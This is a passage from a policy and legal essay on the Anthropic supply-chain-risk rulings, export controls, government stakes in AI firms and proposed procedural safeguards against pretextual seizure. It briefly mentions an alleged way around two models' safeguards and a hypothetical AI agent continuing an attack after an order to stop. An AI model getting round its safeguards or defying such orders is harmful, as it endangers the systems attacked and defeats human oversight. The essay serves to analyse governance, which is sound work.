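Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, blocking the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She left the department free to choose another AI supplier. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the injunction permanent.

Her main finding was that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. Officials could still win by proving they would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

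The government argued that it would have acted anyway, because Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract clause created the risk. Lin rejected this, noting that the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk, and that the first mention of a supply chain risk came after the dispute reached the newspapers. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which implied that accepting the clause would not have protected the company. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among its reasons.

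The memo is stronger evidence than the timing. Lin stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but it also came on the deadline Hegseth had set three days earlier. Even if Amodei had refused in a private letter, officials would have had to act on February 27 or back down. The memo, however, counted Anthropic's press coverage as a risk, which a security assessment has no obvious need to do.

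Lin also found that the designation violated Section 3252, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models it had already delivered, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to forbid every contractor from dealing with Anthropic. He also had to consider less intrusive measures, but the record did not show which, if any, he had considered. Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

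The department did win one of the constitutional arguments, over whether the president's order violated the separation of powers. Its supporters think Lin should have given more weight to security. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, Thayer (2026), a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects that Lin discounted the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

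A clause in Section 3252 appears to prevent federal courts from reviewing a decision if the government limits disclosure of that decision. An analysis in Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this clause, and Lin did decide the case. But a law on AI oversight should not contain a similar clause, because it would give officials an incentive to keep their reasons secret.

### The D.C. Circuit reaches the opposite result

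Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports, and agreed to hear the case quickly. But they thought the financial risk to one company was "relatively contained", in a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

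At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticized Hegseth's decision.

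The same two judges formed the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided on September 25. Katsas reasoned that section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and that a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

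The judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the judges found sufficient. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms, and people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle.

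Lin had given the refusals less weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the standard commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Training and updates do give Anthropic influence over the model, but every developer has the same influence over its own models.

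Henderson, in dissent, thought section 4713 requires malicious intent, as section 3252 does. The words around "manipulate" support her, since "sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply an intent to harm. The majority replied that "manipulate" can also describe innocent conduct. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

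The department had also skipped steps that the statute requires before an exclusion. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court treated this as harmless, meaning that following the steps would not have changed the result. This should worry other developers, because officials have little reason to hear a company before punishing it if a court will excuse them whenever their conclusion seems reasonable.

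### Can both courts be right?

The two rulings can be reconciled on the statutes, because Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the first law.

The courts disagree about motive, though they relied on largely the same record. Lin found that officials were punishing criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's advocacy had nothing to do with the designation, which it attributed entirely to the refusal of a contract term.

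The department probably would not have punished Anthropic without the refusal. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave his company clearances and contracts, so his opinions alone do not explain what happened. But criticism probably played some part, because the official justification includes complaints about the press. Plausibly, the contract dispute led the department to drop Anthropic and the public criticism made the punishment harsher. The department could have bought another model and left its contractors alone. Hegseth's attempt to stop them from doing any business with Anthropic went far beyond what replacing the model required, and a disproportionate penalty was one of the warning signs in the earlier cases of expropriation.

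The D.C. Circuit's reading also has consequences for safety rules. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If training a refusal counts as manipulation, officials could consider any of these developers a supply chain risk and choose which one to exclude. A safety audit could even supply the evidence, because an auditor who confirmed that a model reliably refused dangerous requests would also be confirming that its developer could limit what the government did with it. Legislators could prevent this by stating that a safeguard required by law, or disclosed to the buyer in advance, is not in itself a supply chain risk.

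For now, the department is allowed to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other federal agencies can use Claude, and Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal against her August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* found no further action in that case.

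On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case over the defense supply risk ban, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

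### The export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, while both lawsuits were undecided, the government issued an export-control directive covering two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited an alleged way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic shut off access for all users. The government withdrew the directive about 18 days later, after testing and subject to conditions.

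Export law lets the government act unusually quickly. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular product by writing to the company that makes it, without first publishing a rule for comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on commercial exports, also exempts such decisions from the law that courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies' actions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it would struggle to get a judgment within 18 days.

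Export rules can also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's country. If officials apply this principle to the use of a model, a developer that does not know its users' nationalities cannot comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. Its only safe course may be to close the service to everyone. Officials can therefore cause a nationwide shutdown by restricting foreigners' access, without having to order or defend the shutdown itself.

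The best evidence of a genuine security purpose is that officials accepted a remedy and withdrew the directive. If they had wanted to ruin Anthropic, they could have kept it in force, as the Russian authorities kept Yukos's assets frozen while ignoring its offers to settle. They withdrew the directive while Anthropic was still suing the government in two courts, so they cannot have required it to drop the lawsuits. A flaw in a powerful model's safeguards is also a legitimate concern, whoever made the model.

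The suspicion comes mainly from the history between the two sides. Less than four months earlier, the president had threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful while agencies stopped using Claude. The alleged fault was also common, since the UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. A government that restricts models for this reason can therefore choose its target. A milder measure, such as a short deadline to fix the flaw, might have worked just as well. Even a brief shutdown can serve as a warning, because lifting the order does not bring back the customers the company lost.

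The outcome does not show whether the flaw was serious enough to justify the directive, or whether a developer on better terms with the White House would have received one. To judge the flaw's seriousness, an independent expert would need the written description that officials gave Anthropic, if they gave one, and test results from before and after the repair. A description detailed enough for another team to reproduce the flaw would be good evidence of a real concern. The expert would also need to know the conditions for withdrawing the directive, because requiring stronger safeguards would fit its stated purpose, but requiring a promise about military contracts would not. To judge whether relations with the White House made a difference, the expert would need to know how officials responded to similar flaws in other companies' models.

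### Government shares in technology companies

The Trump administration has held talks about taking equity stakes in AI developers, and OpenAI has reportedly offered the government one. A stake makes the government a part-owner, with a claim on future profits and possibly voting rights. Taking a stake is a much smaller step than nationalisation, in which the state takes control of the whole company.

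The main precedent is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using federal grant money that Intel was already due to receive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Since taxpayers were going to pay anyway, getting shares looks better for them than getting nothing in return.

The deal's origins are less reassuring. On August 7 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately over his ties to Chinese companies. The two men met a few days later, and the government announced the stake on August 22. Trump said that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the United States $10 billion. Tan may simply have satisfied the president about his investments. But the government learns nothing about Tan's connections by holding shares in Intel,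 so the deal itself did not answer the security concern.

In June 2025 the government also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, without paying for it, when Trump approved the company's purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel after a national security review. The share lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters or production abroad. These powers are somewhat related to the review's stated purpose of protecting American steelmaking. The case also shows that officials who can block a transaction can obtain lasting control rights as a condition of approving it.

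No public evidence shows that any government has used an audit or inspection of an AI developer to obtain shares. OpenAI's reported offer is not such evidence, because a company may want the government as a shareholder to gain easier access to contracts or protection from strict rules. An offer made for those reasons would be closer to industry capture than to extortion.

### Why an inspector should not be a shareholder

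A government that inspects a developer and also wants to buy its shares has a reason to find faults before the purchase and overlook them afterwards.

Suppose the government wants to buy 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion. A fair price would be $100 billion. If an official announces a serious safety investigation and the company's value falls by 30%, the same stake costs $70 billion. The official could push the price down without inventing a problem, either by announcing a real one at a convenient moment or by letting the company know that the investigation could end sooner if talks about the stake went well.

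Once the government owns the stake, its interest reverses. If an inspector delayed a dangerous model and the company's value fell by 8% as a result, the government would lose $8 billion, which is 800 times the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The government would also profit from being stricter with the developer's competitors. These incentives can influence inspectors even if nobody gives a corrupt order, because inspectors know that the government pays their salaries and can guess which findings it will welcome.

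The danger is greater if the same department both owns shares in a developer and oversees it. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and runs both the testing centre and the office that controls exports. If it took a similar stake in an AI developer, one cabinet secretary would be responsible for the government's shares in the company, the testing of its models and the decisions about where it may sell.

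Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government stake in AI developers would need at least as much separation between ownership and regulation. An independent fund could hold non-voting shares, and the law could forbid the government to negotiate for shares in a company it is investigating. Holding the same percentage of every large developer would remove the temptation to favour one, but the government would still lose money whenever it was strict with the whole industry.

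### Senator Sanders's plan and the case for nationalisation

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public stakes of 50% in AI companies. He also supported the deal that gave the government about a tenth of Intel, arguing that taxpayers should share in the profits of companies they subsidise. A 50% stake would take far more from existing owners. If a $1 trillion developer had to issue the public as many new shares as already existed, its owners would lose half of the company, worth $500 billion. Most governments could not afford to compensate them, and taking the stake without compensation would invite a constitutional challenge.

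The economic argument for public ownership is that AI might move a large part of national income from workers to the owners of a few companies. Public shares would return some of it to everyone, including people whose jobs disappeared. A tax on the companies' profits could raise the same money without giving officials a vote in management. But shares rise in value long before a company reports a profit, and a company would find it harder to use accounting to shrink the public's stake than to reduce its tax bill.

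Supporters of full nationalisation also make a safety argument. Private developers are racing one another, and each fears losing if it takes more time over safety. A single public project could slow down without a domestic competitor overtaking it, and a state may be better than a company at protecting model weights from foreign spies. Supporters add that a technology with great military power should answer to voters rather than shareholders. Hegseth made a similar argument when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the armed forces may use AI.

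However, nationalisation would remove the separation that audits and inspections depend on, because the state would be checking itself. Officials could classify embarrassing findings as secret. Skilled researchers might leave for other countries or smaller companies. A national monopoly would do nothing to ease a race with China, and might make it worse if each government treated its project as a weapon.

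The case for state ownership depends on whether a government would be more careful with AI than the companies are. That surely varies between governments, but the dispute over Claude is a reason not to assume so. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, while the government insisted on leaving both to existing law. Whether or not elected officials should have the last word on such questions, a state-owned Anthropic could not have refused, and the public might never have learned of the government's demand.

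## Procedural safeguards against pretextual seizure

Existing law regulates how officials enter a company's premises, handle its secrets and explain their decisions. It protects the company much less once officials have suspended its product and are waiting for it to give in.

### What American law already limits

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches of businesses as well as homes. In the leading case on inspections, *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, though nobody had complained about the firm. Its owner asked for a warrant, the inspector had none, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that he needed one.

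An inspection warrant is easier to get than a police search warrant, because the agency needs no evidence of a violation. It can show instead that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry. The warrant also tells the owner what the inspector may examine. Without one, the Court wrote, officers would have "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. The government objected that owners would use the delay to hide violations. The Court replied that an inspector turned away at the door could get a warrant without telling the owner and come back unannounced.

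A lottery should satisfy this standard. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a later case in which a Texas court upheld a warrant to inspect a steel company partly because the agency had chosen the company at random.

Closely regulated industries get less protection. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), the justices let police inspect a Brooklyn car junkyard without a warrant because New York already licensed such businesses and made them keep records. They set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

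- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The regulation would not work if inspectors needed warrants.
- The statute does a warrant's job by telling owners to expect inspections for specific purposes, and by limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Few industries count as closely regulated. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. According to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Court ruled 5–4 against the law because it gave hotels no chance for review before they had to comply. The digital rights group EFF notes that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: alcohol, guns, mining and car junkyards. The majority thought that hotels, unlike those businesses, posed no "clear and significant risk to the public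 welfare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015).

A frontier developer does not clearly belong in either group. It has no long history of regulation, and no American law yet requires it to hold a licence. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) that the thoroughness and regularity of regulation matter more than its age. It reasoned that otherwise officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without warrants. A developer whose agents had broken into other companies' computers would also struggle to argue that it posed no more risk than a hotel. Congress could therefore weaken developers' constitutional protection by regulating them more thoroughly, which is a good reason to write a warrant requirement into the statute.

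*Burger* also shows how little these cases restrict inspectors' motives. The record did not explain why the police had picked that junkyard, and New York's highest court had concluded that the inspection law was really a convenient way to look for stolen goods. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway. Under its test, an inspection programme must have proper limits, but an inspector who stays within them is largely free to have another reason for the visit.

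#### Access, secrets and contrived reasons

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. A developer might argue that weekly inspections of its data centre are also a taking, but the Court added that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings, especially where the government makes reasonable inspections a condition of a licence or registration. A law that required AI developers to register and accept reasonable inspections would fit this exception well.

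*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) matters more to developers because it concerns trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency could disclose some of the data or use them to assess competitors' products. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government takes that property if it discloses the secrets or uses them to assess competitors' products after guaranteeing confidentiality by law. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted when the law gave no such guarantee. Whether a developer has a claim when officials share its secrets could therefore depend on whether an AI statute guarantees confidentiality. Even a successful claim leads to compensation, which is a poor remedy for a leaked model.

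The closest American precedent on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and his staff had then looked for an agency to request it. Five justices concluded the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back to him.

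The ruling offers limited protection. It allows officials to have political reasons as long as their stated reason is also genuine, and courts normally look beyond an agency's own file only after a strong showing of bad faith. The secretary was also free to try again with a genuine explanation, but the deadline for printing the forms left the administration too little time. The ruling rests on the general law for reviewing federal agencies, and most export-control decisions are exempt from that law.

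### When monitoring a data centre searches its customers

Many developers rent their computers from cloud companies that also serve hospitals and banks. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* (2025) that an order to inspect a cloud company's machines can therefore amount to a search of its customers.

The argument for constitutional protection depends on the type of data. Customers have little protection for facts that a provider records for its own business, such as how much computing they bought and when. Courts have treated dialed phone numbers similarly. The argument is stronger for encrypted training data, because the customer has deliberately restricted access to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services designed to prevent even their own staff from reading such data.

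The Fourth Amendment applies only if the government is responsible for the search. Lu draws on cases about images of child abuse, where appeals courts have held that a company that chooses to scan its customers' files is not acting for the government, even though it must report what it finds. A law that forced the company to scan could make it a government agent. By this reasoning, a cloud company could probably be made to report a large training run it knew about, but a duty to examine customers' models for malicious purposes would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. Automated alarms are also legally uncertain, because appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed.

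No court has applied these cases to compute monitoring. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that encryption creates no right to privacy because it resembles translating a text into another language. Lu replies that an outsider can learn a language but cannot practically guess a key, and that the Supreme Court's later decisions on mobile phones take more account of how people use technology. Lu's view seems better, though the question is far from settled. Lu also argues, more speculatively, that forcing a company to write decryption software would violate its freedom of speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted its help unlocking a phone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question.

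A legislature can avoid most of this uncertainty by limiting routine reports to the amount of computing used and the customer's identity, and requiring a warrant for anything else. Lu admits, however, that the facts easiest to measure may reveal little about how dangerous a model is.

### Europe and investment treaties

The EU's AI Act gives developers several procedural rights. When the European Commission demands access to a general-purpose model, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons. If it wants access to check compliance, it must first find that the information it requested was insufficient. Developers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Developers can respond to preliminary findings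 before the Commission fines them, and EU judges can cancel the fine or change its amount.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects companies' property. A state may take or control that property if it follows its own laws, acts in the public interest, and strikes a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights. Article 18 also forbids states from using a permitted restriction for a hidden purpose.

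After the Yukos case, the European Court of Human Rights made hidden purposes easier to prove. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), it accepted circumstantial evidence and asked which purpose had predominated. It found that Georgia had lawfully detained a former prime minister but later used his detention mainly to extract information about other matters. An inquiry into a developer could likewise begin legitimately and become a pretext. However, most successful Article 18 claims have involved detained politicians and activists, so a company would have less precedent to rely on.

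A foreign owner may also have a claim under an investment treaty. Many newer treaties state that non-discriminatory measures to protect public welfare are not indirect expropriations, except in rare circumstances. Arbitrators consider the owner's loss, what the state had led the owner to expect, and the character of the measure. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), the tribunal ordered Mexico to pay a Spanish company about $5.5 million after regulators refused to renew the permit for its waste site. The tribunal found that the site's violations were minor and that local political opposition was the main reason for the refusal. A developer cannot normally use such a treaty against its own government, so Anthropic could not have brought a similar claim against the United States.

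### Eleven safeguards, in order

Most of these laws help a company only after it has gone to court, often years later. A statute on AI oversight could instead build protection into each step of an inquiry:

| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose targets by a published rule or by lot | An official singles out a critic | Inspectors visit some companies that pose little risk |
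| 2. State the purpose and scope in writing | Officials search for anything embarrassing | A newly discovered danger needs a new authorisation |
| 3. Require an independent warrant for intrusive steps | Officials demand code or customers' data as leverage | Some delay, and judges need technical advice |
| 4. Have separate people inspect, decide and benefit | An official finds a fault in order to gain from the penalty | More staff, and less shared knowledge |
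| 5. Give the company a chance to cure the fault | Officials keep a repairable fault alive as leverage | A dishonest company gains time to hide evidence |
| 6. Use the least severe effective measure | A small breach leads to a shutdown | The milder measure may fail |
| 7. Set an expiry date | A temporary order becomes permanent | Officials must prove a lasting danger repeatedly |
| 8. Review orders quickly | A company gives in because it cannot afford to wait | Judges decide on incomplete evidence |
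| 9. Compensate for unjustified orders | Officials can inflict losses at no cost to the government | Public money, and possibly timid officials |
| 10. Return or destroy copies | The state keeps, uses or leaks a model | Later investigators lose evidence |
| 11. Bar the state and rivals from acquiring assets through the case | An inquiry becomes a way to take over the company | The bar may exclude the most capable buyer |

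#### Before anyone enters

A selection rule offers little protection if officials can argue about who meets it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a compute threshold leaves open, such as whether to count computation used to create artificial training data, or to count work twice when a training run crashes and restarts. Companies can exploit these ambiguities to stay just below the threshold, which gives regulators a reason to investigate how those companies train their models. An official looking for a pretext could use the same ambiguities.

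Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using developers' total spending on AI research or compute to decide which ones to cover. An accountant could check that figure without learning how a company trains its models. The rule would still need an exception for dangerous models that were cheap to build. A lottery could then select which of the covered companies receive routine visits.

A written scope can also become a formality. In *Barlow's*, the government told a court that the visit was part of an inspection programme, but did not describe the programme or explain why it included that firm. The court granted the order anyway. A warrant to inspect an AI developer should name the suspected violation or selection rule, the models, the types of record and the dates. The Supreme Court thought a careful description particularly important for documents, where an inspector can easily look into unrelated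 matters.

An inspector could count the chips in a randomly selected data centre without further permission, but should need a warrant from a judge to copy source code, examine model weights or read customers' data. Managed access would limit what the inspector saw in both cases.

The statute would have to separate inspectors from decision-makers, because the Constitution does not require it. *Burger* allowed police officers to carry out regulatory inspections and make arrests for what they found. For AI, one team should gather the evidence and another should choose the penalty. Neither should work for a department that owns the developer's shares or is negotiating to buy its models.

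#### While the inquiry is under way

The time allowed for repairs should depend on how dangerous the problem is. A developer with incomplete records might get 30 days, while one with poorly protected model weights might get two days and have to disconnect the model from outside networks in the meantime. Independent testers should confirm the repair, since a developer could otherwise fix only the case the inspector tried.

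To justify a severe measure, officials should record which milder ones they considered and why each would fail. Better monitoring would give them more alternatives. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, it might meet its security aims without restricting exports to whole countries. A regulator that could confirm that a developer had switched off one dangerous function would likewise have less reason to suspend the whole model.

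Every restrictive order should end on a fixed date unless officials show a judge that the danger continues. They should not be able to renew it by repeating the original accusation.

#### What the government may keep

If an inspector copies a model and later returns it, nobody can prove that no other copy exists, so the safest course is to avoid copying it. If a judge allows a copy, a court custodian should encrypt it and log everyone who uses it. At the end of the case, the custodian would delete the copy but keep its hash, which could later confirm whether a model was the one examined. The developer could be required to keep its own copy for several years in case investigators needed to test it again.

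The bar on acquisition should last for the whole case and perhaps two years afterwards. It should cover discounts and contract terms as well as shares, chips and models. A judge should have to approve and publish any settlement, so that officials cannot hide such a concession in it.

Two exceptions seem necessary. A developer going bankrupt may need to sell to a competitor, and should be able to do so through an open sale run by an independent trustee. A legislature should also remain free to nationalise a company openly and pay for it. If a model is too dangerous to leave with its developer, a custodian could hold it with no right to use it.

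### What an 18-day suspension costs

Suppose officials suspend a model that earns its developer $10 million a day. An 18-day suspension, about as long as the June export directive lasted, would cost the developer $180 million. Compensation on this scale would have to come from a central fund, because officials whose agency had to pay from its own budget would be afraid to stop a dangerous model.

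Current American law might not provide compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. A statute could require payment when a judge finds that officials had no reasonable basis for an order, while still protecting officials who made a reasonable mistake.

Officials can also apply more pressure the longer a developer has to wait for a judge. An official could offer to lift the suspension immediately if the developer drops its restrictions on military use. Even a developer certain of winning in court would lose $300 million by waiting 30 days, so it would save money by accepting any demand that cost it less than that. If a judge reviewed the order after 3 days, the developer would lose only $30 million by refusing.

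Few companies can be certain of winning. Suppose that the developer has a 90% chance, and that losing would keep the model suspended for another 60 days at a cost of $600 million. This adds an expected $60 million to the cost of refusing, for a total of $90 million with a 3-day review and $360 million with a 30-day review. The developer would therefore give in to a demand that cost it $200 million if the review took 30 days, but not if it took 3. The difference would be larger if customers left for good during a long suspension.

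If the danger is real, delay costs the public far more. Suppose that each day a model stays in service carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $20 billion. If officials had to wait 3 days for a hearing before suspending it, the chance of a disaster during the wait would be about 3%, and the expected harm about $600 million. With a 30-day wait, the chance would be about 26% and the expected harm about $5.2 billion.

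If the danger were real, keeping the model in service for another day would cost the public about $200 million in expected harm, while suspending it for a day would cost the developer $10 million in lost earnings. By this measure, officials should suspend the model at once if they think there is more than a 5% chance that the danger is real. If the possible disaster would cost only $1 billion, however, a day's expected harm would be $10 million, and officials would need to be practically certain of the danger before suspending the model.

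A judge working quickly could also restore a dangerous model by mistake. If the model returned to service on day 3 and ran until a full hearing on day 30, the chance of disaster during that period would be 24%. At the first review, the judge should therefore decide only whether officials have credible evidence of a serious danger and whether a milder order would contain it. Officials should need stronger proof at the full hearing.

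### When companies use the safeguards to stall

Each safeguard gives a developer's lawyers something to dispute. They could challenge the selection rule, then the scope of the warrant, then the choice of penalty, and appeal each time they lost. In *Barlow's*, the inspector asked to enter in September 1975 and the Supreme Court ruled in May 1978, 32 months later. A frontier developer could replace its models several times in that time.

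The Court expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant, and it had seen no evidence of widespread refusals. That is less reassuring for AI, because a developer that earns $10 million for each day it delays an inspection has much more to gain from years of litigation than a small plumbing firm does, and it can afford excellent lawyers.

The law could easily prevent some of this by requiring a company to raise all its objections at one hearing and to preserve its logs from the moment it learns of the inquiry. An appeal should not suspend an order unless a judge says so. These rules would shorten ordinary disputes, but the process would still be too slow if a model were attacking other systems.

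Such cases need an emergency route in which officials act first. American law already leaves room for one. The general rule from *Patel*, quoted by SCOTUSblog, requires a chance of review before compliance "absent consent, exigency, or the like", and exigency means an emergency. The route could work like this:

1. An official certifies that a trigger published in advance has occurred, such as an AI agent's attack continuing after an order to stop it. A second body under separate control must agree, by telephone if necessary.
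2. The emergency order stops only the dangerous activity. Officials may isolate the model and preserve its logs, but they may not copy the model, transfer it or impose a fine.
3. The developer receives written reasons and the main evidence within 24 hours. If some evidence is secret, a lawyer with security clearance argues the developer's side.
4. A judge with technical advisers reviews the order within 3 days. The order lapses if the judge does not confirm it, but any delay that the developer causes extends the deadline.
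5. A full hearing follows within 30 days. Officials cannot issue a second emergency order on the same facts.

Mehta proposes similar triggers, including a test result that crosses a danger threshold declared in advance. Such a result would tighten controls on a model immediately, without waiting for slower measures of risk. But no list of triggers will cover every danger. The law could allow an emergency order on grounds outside the list if a judge reviewed it within 24 hours instead of three days.

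The statute should also explicitly require the reviewing judge to decide independently whether the evidence shows a credible danger. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the defense secretary's conclusion about Anthropic was reasonable, and a judge applying that standard in a three-day review would approve almost anything. Judges may still defer to officials who mention national security, especially with so little time, so the later hearing remains important.

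Officials would be tempted to describe ordinary cases as emergencies because emergency orders don't require a prior warrant. Publishing the number of emergency orders and the share that judges overturned would make this visible. Even an honest mistake would cost the developer in the example $30 million before the first review. The power to stop a real attack justifies that cost, provided that the order gives officials only time.

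### The safeguards applied to earlier cases

Yukos is the hardest of these cases because no procedure can restrain a government whose courts refuse to rule against it. In the other cases, at least one of the safeguards could plausibly have changed what happened or made the official reasons easier to judge.

| Case | Most relevant safeguards | What they might have changed | What would remain in dispute |
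|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican oil, 1938 | Separate people; chance to cure | Neutral accountants could have checked the companies' profits, and officials would have had to consider the late offer to pay | Whether Mexico should have nationalised the industry openly |
| Yukos | Least severe measure; fast review; bar on acquisition | Russia would have had to consider other assets first, and Rosneft could not have bought the main subsidiary | Whether Russian courts would have enforced the rules |
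| Sakhalin-2 | Chance to cure; bar on acquisition | The owners could have answered the charges by repairing the damage, without selling to Gazprom | Whether Shell would have sold a stake anyway |
| Nexperia | Chance to cure; expiry date | Wingtech would have known what it had to do to regain control, and when a court would reconsider | Whether foreign export controls justify keeping Wingtech out |
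| Banco Popular | Bar on acquisition, with its exception for insolvency | Without the exception, the bar would have blocked the sale to Santander | Whether the later valuation was independent enough |
| Anthropic's supply chain designations | Separate people; least severe measure | Someone other than the contract negotiator would have assessed the risk, and the department might simply have bought another model | Whether training a model to refuse tasks creates a supply chain risk |
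| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Written purpose; fast review; published settlement | A judge could have examined the alleged flaw within days, and the public could have read the conditions for lifting the order | Whether officials would have treated another developer the same way |
| Government stake in Intel | Bar on acquisition | Possibly nothing, because the president's demand that the chief executive resign was not a formal inquiry | Whether the bar should also cover informal threats |
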